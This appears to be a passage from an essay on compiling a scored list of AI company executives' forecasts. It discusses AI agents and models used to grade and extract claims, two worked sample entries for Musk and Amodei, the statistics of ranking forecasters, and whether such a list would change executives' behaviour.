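Bosse and colleagues also used AI agents to determine how their 1,499 questions turned out. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each question on the web, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. An expert checked 100 of the answers and found four errors: two wrong verdicts and two questions that the agents should have annulled. The researchers used this check to estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

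That is accurate enough for a first pass. Checking an answer by hand took the expert 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI, so two people could each grade the same 300 forecasts in about 130 hours of combined work. The Gemini agents disagreed with one another on only 131 of the 1,499 questions. Checking only those by hand would have taken about 28 hours instead of 325, but would have missed the errors on which the agents agreed. The agents tended to accept search results without checking whether the criterion allowed that source, and without human review they wouldn't have annulled any questions. People should therefore also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

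The agents worked on questions that had already been screened, and few executives' forecasts would pass the same screening. Other agents had drafted 14,073 questions, and the researchers kept only those that AI reviewers rated as excellent, unambiguous and almost certain to be answerable.

Software did far worse at finding claims in companies' own filings. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 filings for initial public offerings. Three people marked the forward-looking claims in each filing, and the researchers kept the 5,066 that at least two readers had marked. They then asked ten AI models to find the same claims. Fewer than 18 percent of the passages each model picked out matched a claim the readers had marked. Google's Gemma 4 found the largest share of the readers' claims, 83 percent, but someone compiling a list with it would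 have had to discard roughly five passages for every one worth keeping.

Software should find dated forecasts more easily than the broader set of statements the study counted, which included mission statements and general ambitions. For a list of 20 executives, it is probably best to have software select more passages than needed and two people choose from them. Missing a forecast would do more harm than selecting an irrelevant passage, because nobody reviews a passage the software didn't find.

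Kannan and colleagues also had people and models judge whether companies had delivered on 1,000 of the claims. The models agreed with the human verdicts on 18 to 44 percent of the claims. Marking every claim "delivered" would have matched the human verdicts on 37 percent. Given the same evidence, one model marked 4.5 percent of the claims as delivered and another marked 50.7 percent, so the choice of model could decide whether a company looked reliable. A plausible total also doesn't show that the individual verdicts are reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 37.5 percent as delivered, almost the same share as the human graders, but disagreed with them on most of the individual claims.

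Most of the models in that study were small or old, and the strongest current ones would presumably do better. But the human graders also struggled, calling 29.7 percent of the claims indeterminate. They found 3.1 percent not delivered and 0.7 percent reversed. The researchers had chosen filings with letters from founders or chief executives, which are full of ambitions, so these figures don't show how often companies keep their word. The figures do suggest that much of the difference between this study and Bosse's comes from the wording of the claims, since both human and AI graders need a clear criterion.

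### Two sample entries

On November 10, 2026, Musk wrote on X that the forthcoming Grok 4.8, from his company xAI, would not be as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that a later model, Grok 5, would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) summarises this as "could overtake it within months", which adds a hedge and drops the deadline of two or three months. The table lists his forecast beside Amodei's 2025 unemployment forecast.

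| | Musk on Grok 5 | Amodei on unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Post on X, November 10, 2026; the entry should reproduce it in full | Axios interview, May 28, 2025; reporters' paraphrase |
| Kind of claim | Capability | Job loss |
| Forecast | Grok 5 will pass Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months | AI could push US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent in one to five years |
| Deadline | February 10, 2027 | End of May 2030 |
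| True if | xAI has released Grok 5, and it scores higher than Opus 5.5 on Epoch AI's index of general capability; a tie doesn't count | The official monthly rate reaches 10 percent, and unemployment has risen at least one point more among the most exposed quarter of workers than among those with no exposure |
| If the evidence is missing | Use the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index; annul if neither index covers both models by April 10, 2027 | Graders calculate the comparison from the government's household survey |
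| Confidence | Graders agree a range from the wording of the post | No score unless Amodei gives odds, because "could" doesn't imply any |
| Baseline | Opus 5.5 stays ahead | Unemployment stays at about 4.2 percent |
| Linked statements | September 2026: Grok 5 might beat every current model (no deadline, so not graded) | Same interview: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go (separate entry) |
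| Question for the speaker | Must Grok 5 be on public release by then? | Was "could" your word, and what odds did you have in mind? |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open | Open; the rate was 4.0 percent in November |

The compilers have to choose the index for Musk's forecast now, because different measures can give different answers. In August, Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis Agentic Index, which tests how well models use tools and carry out multi-step tasks (24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026)). A month later, Musk said that the next version, Grok 4.7, was roughly equal to Opus 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). By that index, xAI had caught up one version earlier than Musk thought. The entry should also say which settings count, since models can score higher when they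 spend longer on a task. Comparing each model's best published score would be fair to both companies.

Musk's deadline looks tight. He said in September that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week, but on November 10 it was only entering reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). He also mentioned in September that a Grok 4.9 would come before Grok 5. These details are useful to anyone estimating his chances, but the entry should say "open" until February 10 or until Grok 5 passes the test. When a user asked in the September exchange how close Grok 4.8 would be to AGI, Musk replied that it would be Grok 5. That remark has no deadline, so it would only count as another undated forecast.

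### Comparing the people on the list

Even a carefully made list will contain too few resolved forecasts to rank most executives. If 10 of an executive's 20 forecasts were correct, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

The Hamilton study had the same difficulty. Hamilton College's *Welcome to beat the press* reports that only nine of the 26 commentators did better than a coin toss. The study covered 472 predictions, an average of 18 each, and a person with 18 predictions has to get 13 right before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Some of the other 17 commentators may therefore have been moderately good forecasters, although many people took the result as proof that pundits know nothing.

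Besides, many of the predictions were about one election campaign. Someone who was right about the main contest would probably have been right about several related questions too, so the 18 predictions amounted to fewer than 18 independent tests. This problem is worse for forecasts about AI. If AI improves faster than most people expect, an optimist will be right about coding, office work and research, and will look like a brilliant forecaster for being right only about the speed of progress.

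The students ranked people by a single score that combined how many predictions they had made, how many were right or wrong and how often they had hedged, according to the blog Sources and Methods. The columnist Paul Krugman came first with 8.2. A single score doesn't show whether a person ranks highly for being accurate or for saying more. A list of executives should give the separate figures and divide them by subject. In July 2026 the State of AI Report counted its past predictions by topic, giving half credit for partial successes. It scored 75 percent on the AI industry but 38 percent on geopolitics, though that gap may be luck because only four predictions were about geopolitics. Still, an executive who mostly predicts product releases shouldn't outrank one who attempts harder subjects.

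### Would a list make executives vaguer?

An executive who doesn't want to appear on a list of misses can stop giving dates. Ed Zitron did much the same after several of his forecasts about AI companies failed. If the heads of AI companies did too, the list would leave the public knowing less about what those executives expect.

Ryan Greenblatt worried that his Redwood Research post, in which he judged Amodei's forecast about code to be false, might discourage specific predictions. He promised to "go out of my way to praise" chief executives who made meaningful short-term predictions. He wanted people to reward leaders for making many checkable forecasts and for admitting when those forecasts fail. He also suggested predictions Anthropic could make for the next three to 12 months, such as which software tasks AI will do on its own and how much it will speed up the company's engineers.

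A list can show how many checkable forecasts each person has made before it shows how many came true. It can also record the date on which a speaker admitted a miss, because an early admission helps anyone relying on the forecast. The miss should still stay on the list, because otherwise a speaker could withdraw every failing forecast the day before its deadline. Greenblatt was more concerned that Amodei hadn't admitted his error than that his forecast had been too bold. He feared that Anthropic would also be late to acknowledge a miss on its expectation of "powerful AI" by early 2027, instead of revising the forecast during 2026.

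Nobody has tested whether praise from researchers changes what chief executives say, and praise is a small reward compared with the investment and publicity that a bold forecast can bring. Those rewards are also a reason to doubt that executives will stop making forecasts. They might, however, leave the dates out of their bold forecasts, and the published count of undated forecasts deters that better than praise does.

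### Would it punish useful warnings?

If an executive gives a 10 percent chance of mass unemployment and it doesn't happen, a list that records only "true" and "false" shows a miss. The same warning gets a Brier score of 0.01, which is nearly perfect. The right of reply lets executives add odds they left out.

A list should record a conditional warning together with its condition, and leave it out of the hit rate if the condition isn't met by the deadline. Armstrong and Sotala separated such warnings from dated predictions in their review of AI forecasts. One of their examples is the economist Robin Hanson's 1994 claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it was easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody has yet built such a system, so his claim hasn't been tested.

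However, the condition has to be in the original statement. An executive who predicted mass layoffs unconditionally can't claim afterwards that the warning must have worked. The compilers also shouldn't exempt everything a speaker calls a warning, because almost any frightening forecast could then go ungraded.

### Would anyone pay attention?

Earlier attempts to hold pundits accountable for their predictions have been discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday Mantic Matt Y* recalls pundits who were sure that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Some apologised after being proved wrong, but the public went on treating them as authorities. Researchers then developed ways to score forecasts, and pundits mostly didn't adopt them. The heads of large companies have even less reason to care about such scores, since they keep their jobs by making money for shareholders, not by forecasting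 well.

Paying too much attention to single errors would also be bad. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the investor Warren Buffett gets some things wrong, and if people stopped trusting anyone who had made a mistake, they would have nobody to listen to.

A list could be useful to interviewers even if the public ignored it. Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman both gave more careful answers when an interviewer questioned them about their exact claims. To prepare such questions, an interviewer needs the quotation, its date and the speaker's later revisions, but not a hit rate.
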